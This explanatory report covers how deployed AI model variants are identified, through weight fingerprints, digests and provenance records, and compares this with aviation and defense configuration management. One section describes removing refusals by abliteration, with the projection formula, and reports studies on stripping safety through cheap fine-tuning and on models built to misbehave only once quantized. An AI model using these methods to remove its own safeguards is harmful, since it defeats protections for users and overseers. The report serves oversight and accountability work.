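# Tracking which AI model variant is running: configuration management, weight fingerprints and provenance records

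## Why does a model's name not tell you which model is running?

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a set of computer files. The largest files hold its weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the fixed plan of calculations that uses them), determine what the model computes. Some developers keep these files on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others publish them, and anyone with enough computing power can then download the files, change the weights and offer the result to the public. A model made by changing another model's weights is a variant of it, and nothing technical stops the maker from keeping the original name.

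Aircraft and defense programs have a similar problem because two aircraft of the same type can carry different parts and software. They handle it with configuration management, which means recording what each machine has installed and which changes were approved. Regulators and accident investigators would likewise benefit from knowing which variant of an AI model runs behind a given service and where it came from. How hard this is to find out depends first on what people do to models once they have the files.

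### Ways of changing the weights

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on new data: medical questions, say, or a company's past support chats. Full fine-tuning adjusts the weights throughout the model, most of them slightly. A cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the layers. A layer's weights form a table of numbers, a matrix $W$. LoRA training produces two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the altered layer computes with

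$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank, which is the dimension that $B$ and $A$ share, is small. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, $W$ holds 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, describe the trace this leaves in the weights. In each layer, a LoRA variant differs from its base by a matrix whose rank is no higher than the rank chosen for training, while full fine-tuning leaves a difference with no such limit.

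LoRA matters for record-keeping because the correction can be distributed as a small separate file, called an adapter. A server can load the untouched base model and then switch the adapter on, so the model that answers is a variant even though every base-model file on the server's disk is genuine.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for checking where a model came from, note that the mainstream merging methods all amount to a weighted sum, exactly or nearly. One common recipe, task arithmetic, starts from a shared base $B$ and adds a scaled portion of what each fine-tuned model $W_i$ learned:

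$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$$

The maker picks the scaling factors $\lambda_i$. Because a merge has several parents, its ancestry branches backwards as well as forwards.

Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model takes less memory and costs less to run. In a simple version, the program divides the weights into small blocks, keeps one scaling factor per block, and replaces each weight with the nearest of sixteen levels, which takes four bits to store instead of sixteen. This changes nearly every weight slightly, but the model still works. Bin Adil and Aamir give a size of about 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, and 4.4 gigabytes for a four-bit copy of one such model, Mistral-7B.

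An abliterated model is a variant that someone has altered to reduce or remove its refusals. The usual method goes back to work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, recorded the internal activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer), and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction $r$ in the space of activations. Scaling it to length one gives $\hat{r}$, and the edit

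$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

stops a layer from writing anything along that direction. When Arditi and colleagues applied it to every layer that could write there, the models largely stopped refusing, with little loss on tests of general ability. The finding held across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights. The procedure needs a few hundred example prompts and no training run.

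Fine-tuning can have the same effect, sometimes by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This cost less than 20 cents, and the resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened the refusals, though less. Quantization can also change a model's behavior for the worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built models that behaved well at full precision and misbehaved once a user quantized them. These experiments used models that are now old, and the exact rates will differ for newer ones, but they show that a safety test of a base model does not carry over to its variants. Each variant needs its own test,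 and testers have to know which variant they are testing.

### One base model, many similar names

These steps can be combined, so one model can lead to many variants. Suppose a developer publishes a model and three people each fine-tune it, making four models. If someone abliterates each of the four, there are eight. If a hobbyist then offers each of the eight in four quantized sizes alongside the full-precision original, there are forty, and most of them will carry the first model's name with a few words added.

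Real families grow less evenly. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the recorded family ties between models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In one of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tuned models and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, but by the time of the study the family had 146 derivatives over five generations.

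The current listing on Hugging Face's *Models* page gives an idea of what a user looking for one particular model sees. Four of the thirty repositories on its front page share the name of a single model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek:

| Repository | What the added words suggest | Downloads shown |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | (the developer's own release) | 117,000 |
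| ISTA-DASLab/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-GSQ-RCO-GGUF | GGUF, a file format common for quantized copies | 1,380,000 |
| orcarouter/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-abliterated-GGUF | refusals removed, then converted to GGUF | 27,100 |
| dealignai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-UNCENSORED-FP8 | refusals removed, numbers stored in 8 bits | 9,150 |

The names are the only evidence in the listing that the last three descend from the first. They are probably accurate, since an uploader who advertises an uncensored model has no reason to hide it, but the uploader chose them and nobody checked them. The converted copy had almost twelve times the downloads of the original, so a person who reports having used "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" at home may well have used that copy.

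Longer names can be harder to interpret. Another repository on the same page, with 1.73 million downloads, has a name that begins with Qwen3.8-27B-TURBO-Fable-Cold-Fusion and continues for nine more words and numbers, including "Uncensored" and "GGUF". Qwen3.8-27B is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fable is a model from the American company Anthropic, but its weights are not public, so the word in this name might refer to training data, a style of answering, or nothing.

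The model name that an online service displays, or returns with each answer, is text that the operator typed into a settings file. An operator can serve an abliterated or heavily quantized copy under the original model's name by leaving out the words that describe the change.

### How many variants there are, and how many have a known parent

Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news story by 华尔街见闻 about the company's summer report, the count rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 new repositories a day. Bin Adil and Aamir give a similar figure of 2.9 million for July. The company's listing has since reached 3,192,960.

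Much of the growth comes from variants of a few popular models. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's mid-2026 report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with 180 to 210 new ones every day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a news story on the report's fall edition, reports that the number had passed 170,000 by the start of December.

Few of these repositories are widely used. In the summer figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. An overseer interested in widespread use could therefore concentrate on about 45,000 repositories. An investigator can't narrow the search this way, because a person who wants a model for a harmful purpose needs to download it only once and may never upload the altered version anywhere.

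Hugging Face has an optional field, base_model, where uploaders can name the model that theirs came from, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that nobody verifies the entries. They cite a finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. That figure comes from a 2025 paper, so it is not a measurement of the site in 2026. Horwitz and colleagues reached a similar number in 2024. They collected over 800,000 model cards, the pages that describe models, and found that 36% of the models had no card. They then had a language model read the remaining cards, and about 35% of those held no useful information about the model's origins. Together the two groups made up about 60% of the models.

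The other 40% had "informative" cards, but Horwitz and colleagues read 500 cards by hand and found that many named only the foundation model at the root of the family, not the models in between. They estimated that fewer than half of the "informative" cards identified the direct parent, which would be about one model in five overall.

A year later, Laufer and colleagues looked at 1.86 million models and found cards for 67%, hardly more than the 64% in the earlier count. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. In 15% of about 320,000 recorded parent-child pairs, the child's license differed from its parent's, often by being looser than the parent's terms seem to allow. The record therefore tends to be worst for the models furthest from a known base, where outsiders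 need it most.

Laufer and colleagues found some chains of derived models nearly 40 generations deep, but such chains are rare in actual use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most-downloaded models on the site, which together account for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They estimate that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. The figure is rough, and their breakdown of second-round methods adds up to more than 7%, perhaps because one model can be counted under several methods.

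Of the modifications in that sample, quantization shows the clearest growth. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025, while merges fell from 3.8% to 1.3% over the same period. Longpre and colleagues also describe a new class of intermediaries, groups that train no base models and repackage other people's for easier use. Three of these groups had over 22% of recent downloads. Finding out which files people run requires looking at these groups at least as closely as at the original developers.

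Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, looked at about 250,000 models with known origins and found that half of them belonged to 20 family trees. The sample leaves out the undocumented majority of models, which could be more varied. If they are similar, though, a model of unknown origin probably descends from one of a few dozen well-known models, and the search for its origin can start with those.

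### The same weights can give different answers

Knowing the exact weights would only partly identify what is running, because users interact with a deployed configuration. This means everything that shapes a running model's answers, including the weights, tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and serving settings.

The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that a model takes as input. The chat template turns a conversation into one string, with special markers for where each user or model turn begins. Training accustoms a model to one such template. If an operator uses a different one or drops a marker by mistake, the model may behave differently even though its weights have not changed. It may lose track of who is speaking, fail to stop, or answer requests that it would have refused in the familiar format, because it learned to refuse in that format.

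The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. One operator can instruct a model to discuss only bank accounts, while another can tell the same model to play a character who never refuses a request. To a customer, these will look like two different models, and testing the first is little help in predicting how the second will behave.

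Serving settings include the degree of randomness. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score $z_i$, and the server picks among them with probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature makes the top-scoring piece nearly certain, and a higher one lets in unlikely continuations. Two users who send the same question to the same weights can get different answers for this reason alone. Operators also decide whether to attach an adapter, how long an answer may run, and whether a separate filter screens the text on its way in or out. An incident report that lists only the model's name omits all of this.

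### What a digest identifies

A cryptographic hash function can test whether two model files are identical. It computes a short value, called a digest, from a file of any size. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. So if a developer publishes the digest of a weight file and an investigator computes the same digest from a file on a suspect's disk, the two files are identical for every practical purpose. A large model comes as many files, and a full check covers each of them, including the tokenizer and chat template.

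A digest is reliable because any change to the weights produces a completely different one, but this also means it can't show that two models are related. After one small step of fine-tuning, a model's digest is as different from the original's as an unrelated model's would be. Bin Adil and Aamir compared sampled weights from a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the full-precision parent, using a similarity measure on which identical weights score 1 and unrelated weights score about 0. The copy scored 0.998, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The copy's digest, however, would be no closer to the parent's than to the unrelated model's.

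Digests can differ even when two models compute the same thing. Splitting the same weights over a different number of files, or editing a line of descriptive text in a file's header, produces new digests. Conversion to GGUF can also rearrange the weights themselves. For models in the Llama family, Bin Adil and Aamir had to undo a reordering of rows in some of the matrices before they could compare a converted model with its source. A matching digest is therefore very strong evidence that the files are identical, but a mismatch is very weak evidence of anything except that the bytes differ. A digest also doesn't show who made the file, so somebody has to vouch for that separately, for example with a digital signature.

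### Identity, lineage and deployment

"Which model is this?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The question of identity is whether this is the exact file that a developer released or a laboratory tested. Anyone who has the file and a trustworthy published digest can answer it in minutes.

A model's lineage is what it was made from. Documents may record this if the maker wrote them honestly. Otherwise, someone has to compare the weights with those of possible ancestors. This comparison produces a judgment of similarity with some rate of error, whereas a digest gives a yes or no.

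In deployment, identifying a model means finding out which one answered a particular request. The person doing this often has no model file, only a web address and some text it returned.

Suppose an investigator has the transcript of a harmful answer from a small company that advertises DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The company hands over a disk, and every file on it matches the digests of the official release. The match establishes the identity and lineage of those files. It does not show whether the server had an adapter switched on that day, what the system prompt was, or whether the company sent night-time traffic to a cheaper abliterated copy on a rented machine. If the digests do not match, the disk might hold a harmless conversion of the official weights or a variant without refusals, and the digests cannot distinguish the two. Comparing the weights could show that the model on the disk descends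 from DeepSeek's, but not that it wrote the answer in the transcript.

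## How do aircraft and defense programs keep track of what is installed?

Configuration management establishes what a machine contains before anyone has to investigate it. *Configuration Management Best Practices* (Duncan and Lager, 2014) defines it as a systematic process for keeping a product consistent with its design and operating requirements throughout its life. The US military designs many of its ships to serve for decades and has to keep replacing and upgrading their parts, so the original drawings would soon be a poor guide to what is on board.

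### The five functions

Duncan and Lager divide configuration management into five functions. The *Configuration Management* chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook lists the same five under slightly different names.

| Function | What the staff do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and management | Decide how much control the product needs and who is responsible for it | A configuration management plan |
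| Identification | Choose the units to control, then name and describe them | A list of configuration items, their identifiers and their approved descriptions |
| Change management | Evaluate each proposed change and approve or reject it | Change requests, with the decisions and the reasons for them |
| Status accounting | Record the present and past state of every item | Reports on configurations and on changes still in progress |
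| Verification and audit | Compare the product with its requirements and its documents | Audit results and a list of discrepancies to correct |

A configuration item is a piece of hardware or software that the program identifies and controls as a unit. Items must be small enough for an airline's records to distinguish two aircraft with different computers, but large enough that mechanics don't spend most of their time on paperwork, as they would if every screw were an item. Programs therefore arrange their items in a hierarchy and give each one a unique identifier and documents that describe it.

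Duncan and Lager recommend identifiers that include the version and revision, and that cover development versions as well as final ones. For software, they would control not only the code the customer runs but also items such as the requirements, the test procedures, the scripts that assemble the program and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A different compiler can turn the same source code into a different program, so a record of the source code alone would be incomplete.

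### Baselines

A baseline is the approved description of an item at a point in time, and engineers define later changes against it. NASA normally uses four, each tied to a formal review.

The functional baseline is set first, at the system definition review. It describes what the whole satellite must do, such as sending back a certain number of pictures a day, and how engineers will verify that it does. The allocated baseline, usually set at the preliminary design review, divides those requirements among the parts. For example, the radio must transmit at a given rate, and the battery must supply a given amount of power. The product baseline, typically set at the critical design review, is the detailed design. It covers each item's physical form, how it fits with adjacent items, and the tests a finished unit must pass. The as-deployed baseline is set last, at the operational readiness review,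 when the documents should include every change and the design is ready for flight.

All four describe the satellite, and any of them can be wrong. Workers may have fitted a different radio from the one in the product baseline, or an engineer may have fixed a fault on the workshop floor without telling anyone. The other functions exist largely to keep the descriptions and the satellite consistent with each other.

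### Approving changes

Once an item has a baseline, an engineer who wants to alter it has to propose the change to a change control board, which NASA calls a configuration control board. The board's chair has authority over the whole program. The members represent the groups the change would affect, and each can commit their group to its share of the work.

The board has to consider much more than whether the new part works. Duncan and Lager suggest that it look at the cost to supplier and customer, the design and testing involved, the effect on spare parts and connected equipment, the manuals and training materials that would need revision, and whether units already delivered would have to be returned for refitting. After approval, somebody has to verify that the change is complete and has caused no unexpected problems.

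NASA classifies a change as major if it significantly affects things such as safety, cost or compatibility with other products, or if it requires refitting products already delivered. A minor change corrects or modifies documents or processes without affecting whether parts are interchangeable.

A waiver is a written agreement that lets a program go ahead without meeting a requirement. At NASA, a waiver does not change the baseline, which is the approved description of the product. Someone who consulted only the baseline would therefore wrongly conclude that the product meets the requirement.

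Status accounting tracks waivers as well as changes, from the first request to the final outcome. It also keeps the historical documents, which accident investigators need most because they have to establish what the machine contained on a particular day. Duncan and Lager think these data should ideally be a by-product of the systems people already use for engineering, manufacturing and maintenance. This seems sensible, because a separate form is easy to forget.

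### Two kinds of audit

A functional configuration audit compares the results of tests, inspections and analyses with the requirements. A physical configuration audit compares an actual unit, built the way production units will be, with the design documents. Each can catch mistakes that the other would miss. A satellite's radio could pass every performance test but contain a chip that appears in no drawing, or it could match its drawings but be too weak to reach the ground.

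Duncan and Lager put the functional audit before the physical one, or at the same time. They also recommend periodic checks of equipment already in use, particularly to confirm that approved modifications have been installed.

### Where the obligation comes from

The main purpose of the US Department of Defense's *Configuration Management* (1992), better known as MIL-STD-973, was to consolidate requirements scattered over several standards. It bound a contractor only as far as the contract invoked it.

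Acquisition reforms that began in June 1994 then moved the department away from imposing its own standards. According to the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), officials were now to ask contractors how they managed configurations and compare the answers with industry practice. In most cases the government would control what a product had to do and leave the design details to the contractor. It would oversee contractors more by checking that their process was adequate than by inspecting the product. The department cancelled MIL-STD-973 effective September 30, 2000, and adopted an industry standard, EIA-649, which first appeared in 1998. SAE International's *Configuration Management Standard* (2011) is the second revision of EIA-649.

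The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020) is the military handbook that accompanies the standard. Its second revision, MIL-HDBK-61B, came out in April 2020. The handbook is for guidance only, and nobody can cite it as a requirement. Under the 2001 edition, a contractor did not have to comply if an official cited it as one. The binding terms are in the contract. *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2015), an article in the department's standardization journal, describes EIA-649-1, a version of the industry standard written for defense contracts. NASA uses another version, EIA-649-2, which has 37 principles under the five functions.

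A defense program can rely on contracts because the government is the customer. Civil aviation depends on public law as well as contracts, because airlines buy their aircraft from private manufacturers, often keep them for decades, and hire other companies to repair them.

### One software update, step by step

The Airbus A320 family uses elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) to help move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. On older units the software came with the hardware, so a mechanic updated it by replacing the computer or, on some computers, a removable part. In 2009 Airbus began to introduce loadable computers, which can receive new software without being removed from the aircraft.

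Suppose Airbus writes a new program for the ELAC that makes hard landings less likely. The change first needs approval as part of the aircraft's design. Airbus then publishes a service bulletin, which describes the modification and tells airlines how to carry it out.

The new program has its own part number, as a pump or a wheel would. GlobalSpec's *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software* (2022) summarizes industry guidance that lists the separate part number as a key feature of loadable software, along with the ability to read that number electronically on board. Loading new software does not change the hardware's part number.

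The airline next receives the file. *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2022), a draft circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, advises airlines to check the digital signature on any software that arrives electronically, to confirm that the file is authentic and was not altered in transit. It also advises them to store the file under access controls, move it on dedicated laptops or tablets, and forbid personal memory sticks. In August 2023, the final version replaced the FAA's 2017 circular of the same name.

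A trained and authorized technician loads the software through an interface in the cockpit or from a portable loader. The technician then opens the LRU IDENTIFICATION page on a cockpit display and compares the part number of the installed software with the number on the disk it came from. (An LRU, or line replaceable unit, is a box that mechanics can swap between flights.) Afterwards the airline enters the work in the aircraft's maintenance records, with a reference to the service bulletin.

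The last step is to report the change to the manufacturer. According to Airbus's *Ensuring a Correct Aircraft Technical Configuration*, each aircraft starts with an "as delivered" configuration, in which it has the latest computer standards (versions of the computers, including their software) and Airbus has made sure that all its systems are compatible. As the airline carries out service bulletins and reports them, Airbus updates a second description, the "as reported" configuration, and uses it to tailor the manuals and parts catalog for that aircraft. If an airline does not report a modification, pilots and mechanics may have procedures for equipment that is no longer there.

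An aircraft may differ from its "as reported" configuration even if the airline reports everything. When the original part is unavailable, the catalog may permit the airline to fit a compatible spare with a different part number, but the manuals continue to follow the "as reported" configuration. Airbus accepts this difference because it has already approved the substitute. Anyone who needs to know exactly what is installed therefore also has to check the aircraft or its maintenance records.

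### Why the number on the box is no longer enough

A mechanic could tell which version of an older computer was installed by reading the label on the box. Two computers with loadable software can have the same hardware number but hold different programs. Airbus warns that checking the hardware number alone "is no longer sufficient", and that airlines must manage software part numbers like those of any other component.

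The warning followed reports of more than 30 incorrect configurations over the previous two years, according to the Airbus article, which is dated June 2021. In every case, an airline had dispatched an aircraft with a computer standard that was not authorized for it. Airbus does not say how many computers airlines replaced in that time, so there is no way to calculate an error rate. The count also excludes cases that nobody noticed or reported.

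Many of these cases involved a failure to check the software number. In a typical one, a technician replaces a failed computer with a spare that has the same hardware number but comes loaded with the wrong software for that aircraft. The label matches, the computer starts up, and the aircraft goes back into service. The FAA is wary of preloaded units because the workshop that loads the software can't be sure which aircraft will receive them.

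An earlier Airbus article, *A320 Family Aircraft configuration* (around 2015), discusses why technicians missed the problem. Some did not realize that the computer had two part numbers. Others trusted the workshop that had supplied it, or just glanced at the label out of old habit. A few airlines' inventory systems could not list a computer's hardware and software separately. Technicians often do this work between flights, under pressure to keep the aircraft on schedule, and the identification check is easy to skip because the computer usually appears to work without it.

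The wrong software can be hard to notice in flight too. Some A320-family aircraft have Sharklets, upturned wingtips introduced with a new software function that limits the load on the wings. If a technician loads ELAC software from before the Sharklets, the aircraft loses that function. It still flies, but the wings may bear loads that the designers did not study, and any fatigue damage would appear much later. Pilots may also believe they have a protection against hard landings or runway overruns when the older software lacks it. Airbus notes that some of these effects are theoretical because nobody has tested these combinations of software and aircraft.

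In June 2021 Airbus also released the Configuration Checker. An airline uploads a file listing the part numbers installed on an aircraft, and the tool compares them with the numbers allowed in each position and reports any mismatch. Only the airline sees the report, and Airbus does not archive the uploaded data. This privacy may encourage airlines to use the tool, but it also means Airbus learns of a mismatch only if the airline chooses to mention it.

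### Who may change a certified aircraft

A list of allowed part numbers works as a control because the law restricts who can add to it. A regulator approves the design of an aircraft type by issuing a type certificate, usually to the manufacturer. The US regulation *Changes to Type Certificates*, published online in the eCFR, defines a minor change to that design as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, apart from some extra categories for noise, emissions and fuel efficiency.

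Whether a change counts as major depends on its effect, so a few altered lines in a flight-control program could be major while a new seat fabric might not. For a minor change, the applicant can use any approval method the FAA accepts, without first sending it supporting data. For a major change, the applicant has to supply the data, show that the change and everything it affects meet the rules, and certify compliance in writing. Approval of a major engine change covers only the configuration on which the applicant made it, unless the applicant shows that the change is compatible with others.

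Companies other than the manufacturer can also modify an aircraft. If one wants to add a satellite internet antenna to an airliner, and the work amounts to a major change, the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates* requires it to apply for a supplemental type certificate. This consists of the FAA's approval of the change together with the original type certificate, so the paperwork for the altered design always identifies the design it started from. If the company lets someone else use the certificate to alter an aircraft, it must give that person written permission.

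Airlines have little freedom to write their own software. The FAA allows an operator to create and revise "user modifiable software" for its own needs, but only in very limited cases. The operator keeps the regulatory responsibility even if it hires an outside developer.

Regulators can also force a change. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive. If the remedy requires a new design, the manufacturer must submit one on request and, after approval, make the details available to every operator. One directive restricted which flight-control modules airlines could install in which positions on the Airbus A350, and Airbus then developed a modification that included two named software standards to remove the danger (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) sent an emergency directive to all known US owners and operators of A320-family aircraft, requiring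 them to replace or modify affected ELACs.

The operator's records link these approvals to individual aircraft. The FAA treats software in installed systems as an aircraft part in almost all cases, so US maintenance rules require an entry whenever someone loads it. The entry should cite the manual or service bulletin behind the change. Exceptions include navigation databases that pilots update and films, music and games in the cabin. The FAA also expects each operator to have a procedure for comparing the software on board with the approved configuration, which may vary between aircraft. It requires this comparison after onboard loading and recommends repeating it at regular intervals. The circular is not binding, and operators may comply in other ways, but the regulations require a record of the work.

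### What the system depends on

The system depends on an authority that can decide which configurations are acceptable. Airbus could call the configuration of each of the 30-odd aircraft incorrect because nobody had authorized that computer standard for that aircraft. It did not have to show that each one was dangerous. An untested combination is forbidden until someone with the right certificate gets it approved, so inspectors don't have to analyze every possible mistake.

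It also depends on people being able to recognize the units they are supposed to control. A certified aircraft belongs to a known fleet, and its computers have fixed positions and part numbers. The identification page works because the software carries a number that a technician can read and compare with an approved list. This check is good at catching honest mistakes, such as a spare loaded for the wrong aircraft. It would be much less useful against someone who disguised one program as another, so the FAA wants signatures and access controls at the earlier steps.

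Finally, someone has to record each change and report it. Airlines have strong reasons to do so, because they need certificates to operate and the FAA can inspect their records. But the manufacturer knows only what airlines report, so if an airline installs new software and forgets to report the service bulletin, Airbus will keep sending it manuals for the old version.

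## How well has that practice worked in service?

The practice has had mixed results. In November 2025, airlines found and replaced one version of a flight-control computer on thousands of Airbus aircraft within days. But the US military still can't say how many spare parts it has bought for its F-35 fighters or where they all are. The 2015 crash of an Airbus A400M may have happened because someone erased data the engines needed while installing the engine software.

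### The A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Those details come from a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced on the search site NTSB Reports (2025).

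Four weeks later, on November 28, Airbus told airlines to replace software standard L104 on one type of elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), the ELAC B, with an earlier standard, L103+ (*Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25*, 2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day, and its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) gave airlines until the end of November 29 to make the change. After that, an affected aircraft could fly only to reach a workshop, making at most three flights without passengers.

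The emergency directive named the two standards but not their part numbers. Technicians could find those in Airbus's alert:

| Type of ELAC B | Part number with L104 | Part number with L103+ |
|---|---|---|
| Can receive new software on board | 3945129118 | 3945129117 |
| Cannot receive new software on board | 3945128224 | 3945128223 |

Only the last digit differs in each row, but a technician who opened the identification page in the cockpit could tell from it which standard the aircraft had.

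Whether an aircraft needed work depended on its model and other modifications as well as its computer standard. The alert covered every A320neo-family aircraft with L104, but it covered older models with L104 only if they also had Sharklets or a certain setting of the function that limits the load on the wings. Airbus defined these combinations by modification number, so an airline had to know which computers and other modifications each aircraft had.

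Airlines did not always get this right at first. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that American Airlines initially said 340 of its aircraft were affected, then revised the number to 209. The lower figure is probably correct, because it fits the FAA's later estimate that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft under its directive were in the affected group. JetBlue had 150 affected aircraft, Frontier 144, Delta about 50 and United six. Adding American's 209 gives a total of about 559, while adding 340 gives about 690.

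The work took about three hours per aircraft, which the FAA priced at $255 in labor. If the aircraft could load software on board, a technician read the part numbers of both ELACs, loaded L103+ onto one, and read its software number again before doing the same with the other. On other aircraft, technicians had to replace both computers. The airline then had a week to report the work to Airbus.

Airbus's parts catalog restricts which ELACs can replace each other, and some of those restrictions briefly conflicted with the return to L103+. Airbus needed up to a week to amend the catalog. Under the alert, airlines were to disregard the affected restrictions until then.

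By December 1, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification, so airlines had dealt with more than 98% of them in three days. They may have changed fewer computers than this suggests, because the 6,000 could include aircraft that turned out to need no work, as many of American's did. The response was still very fast for a worldwide fleet.

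Airbus revised its alert twice by November 29 to clarify which configurations were affected. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* replaced the emergency directive and put the part numbers into the legal text. It also widened the permitted replacements from L103+ to any later, unaffected ELAC that Airbus approves for the aircraft. The new directive defines the affected group by the alert's second revision, whereas the FAA's rule of January 2026 uses the first. An airline's records therefore need to show which revision of the alert it followed and which software version it installed.

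### The suspected cause

In its public statement of November 28, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data" needed by the flight controls. The alert to airlines described a vulnerability in ELAC B computers with L104 during solar flares. Airbus said that earlier ELAC B standards did not have this vulnerability.

Investigators have been more cautious. The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates to January 29, 2026, says only that Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's July directive also calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor, although its announcement was less guarded and referred to a "susceptibility introduced by a software update". The French notice says the nose probably dropped during a switchover between ELACs, and does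 not mention radiation.

These accounts could all be true, since radiation might have caused a fault that led to the switchover. But the difference between them matters in court. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers allege JetBlue already knew of a recurring problem with ELAC switchovers across its fleet. The NTSB had not finished its investigation when it published the preliminary report.

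The airlines could act without waiting for an answer because they needed to know only which standard to remove, which aircraft had it, and which standard to install instead. The news site ch-aviation described the software fix as essentially the reverse of a recent update. But configuration management had not kept the suspect software off the aircraft, because L104 was an approved standard, and an aircraft can match its approved configuration and still have a fault that the approval process missed.

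### The F-35's parts records

The F-35 program has struggled with its records of the parts installed on each aircraft and of the spares that the government owns. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described problems with the records of installed parts in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020).

Some F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and how many hours they have left before replacement. These records were supposed to be kept in a central computer system called ALIS. Under the program's rules, an aircraft was ready to fly only if ALIS had the record for every such part on board. This strict form of configuration control might have worked well if the records had been good.

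GAO visited five of the ten US sites with F-35s, and users at all five said electronic records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS would then signal that an aircraft should not fly, often when mechanics knew the parts were safe and correctly installed. At one site, users counted between zero and 400 such problems a week during six months of 2019. Many parts arrived without a record. The Defense Department's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts (81%) delivered to one location in June 2018 had none.

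To cope with this, users tracked information manually that ALIS should have captured. At one site, they estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of three to five full-time employees. Another site reported that its aircraft spent 9,262 hours on the ground in a year, or 9% of possible flight hours, because of unresolved requests for help with ALIS. Most of these requests concerned missing or inaccurate parts records.

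Squadron leaders could also overrule the system. At the site with up to 400 problems a week, they commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 bad or missing records. This was often reasonable, but users worried that people who ignored so many false alarms would eventually ignore a real one. They also worried about overlooking something important in the spreadsheets they used in place of the system.

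Most of this evidence comes from interviews and users' own estimates. GAO chose the sites to cover different services and types of work, so the figures do not give an error rate for the whole fleet. But the complaints were the same at all five sites, and the inspector general's count supports them.

The Defense Department has since renamed the system ODIN. In April 2026 the department showed GAO that it had a process for measuring ODIN's performance and effect on the fleet, and GAO closed its recommendations from the 2020 report. Having this process is progress, but it doesn't mean the parts records are now accurate.

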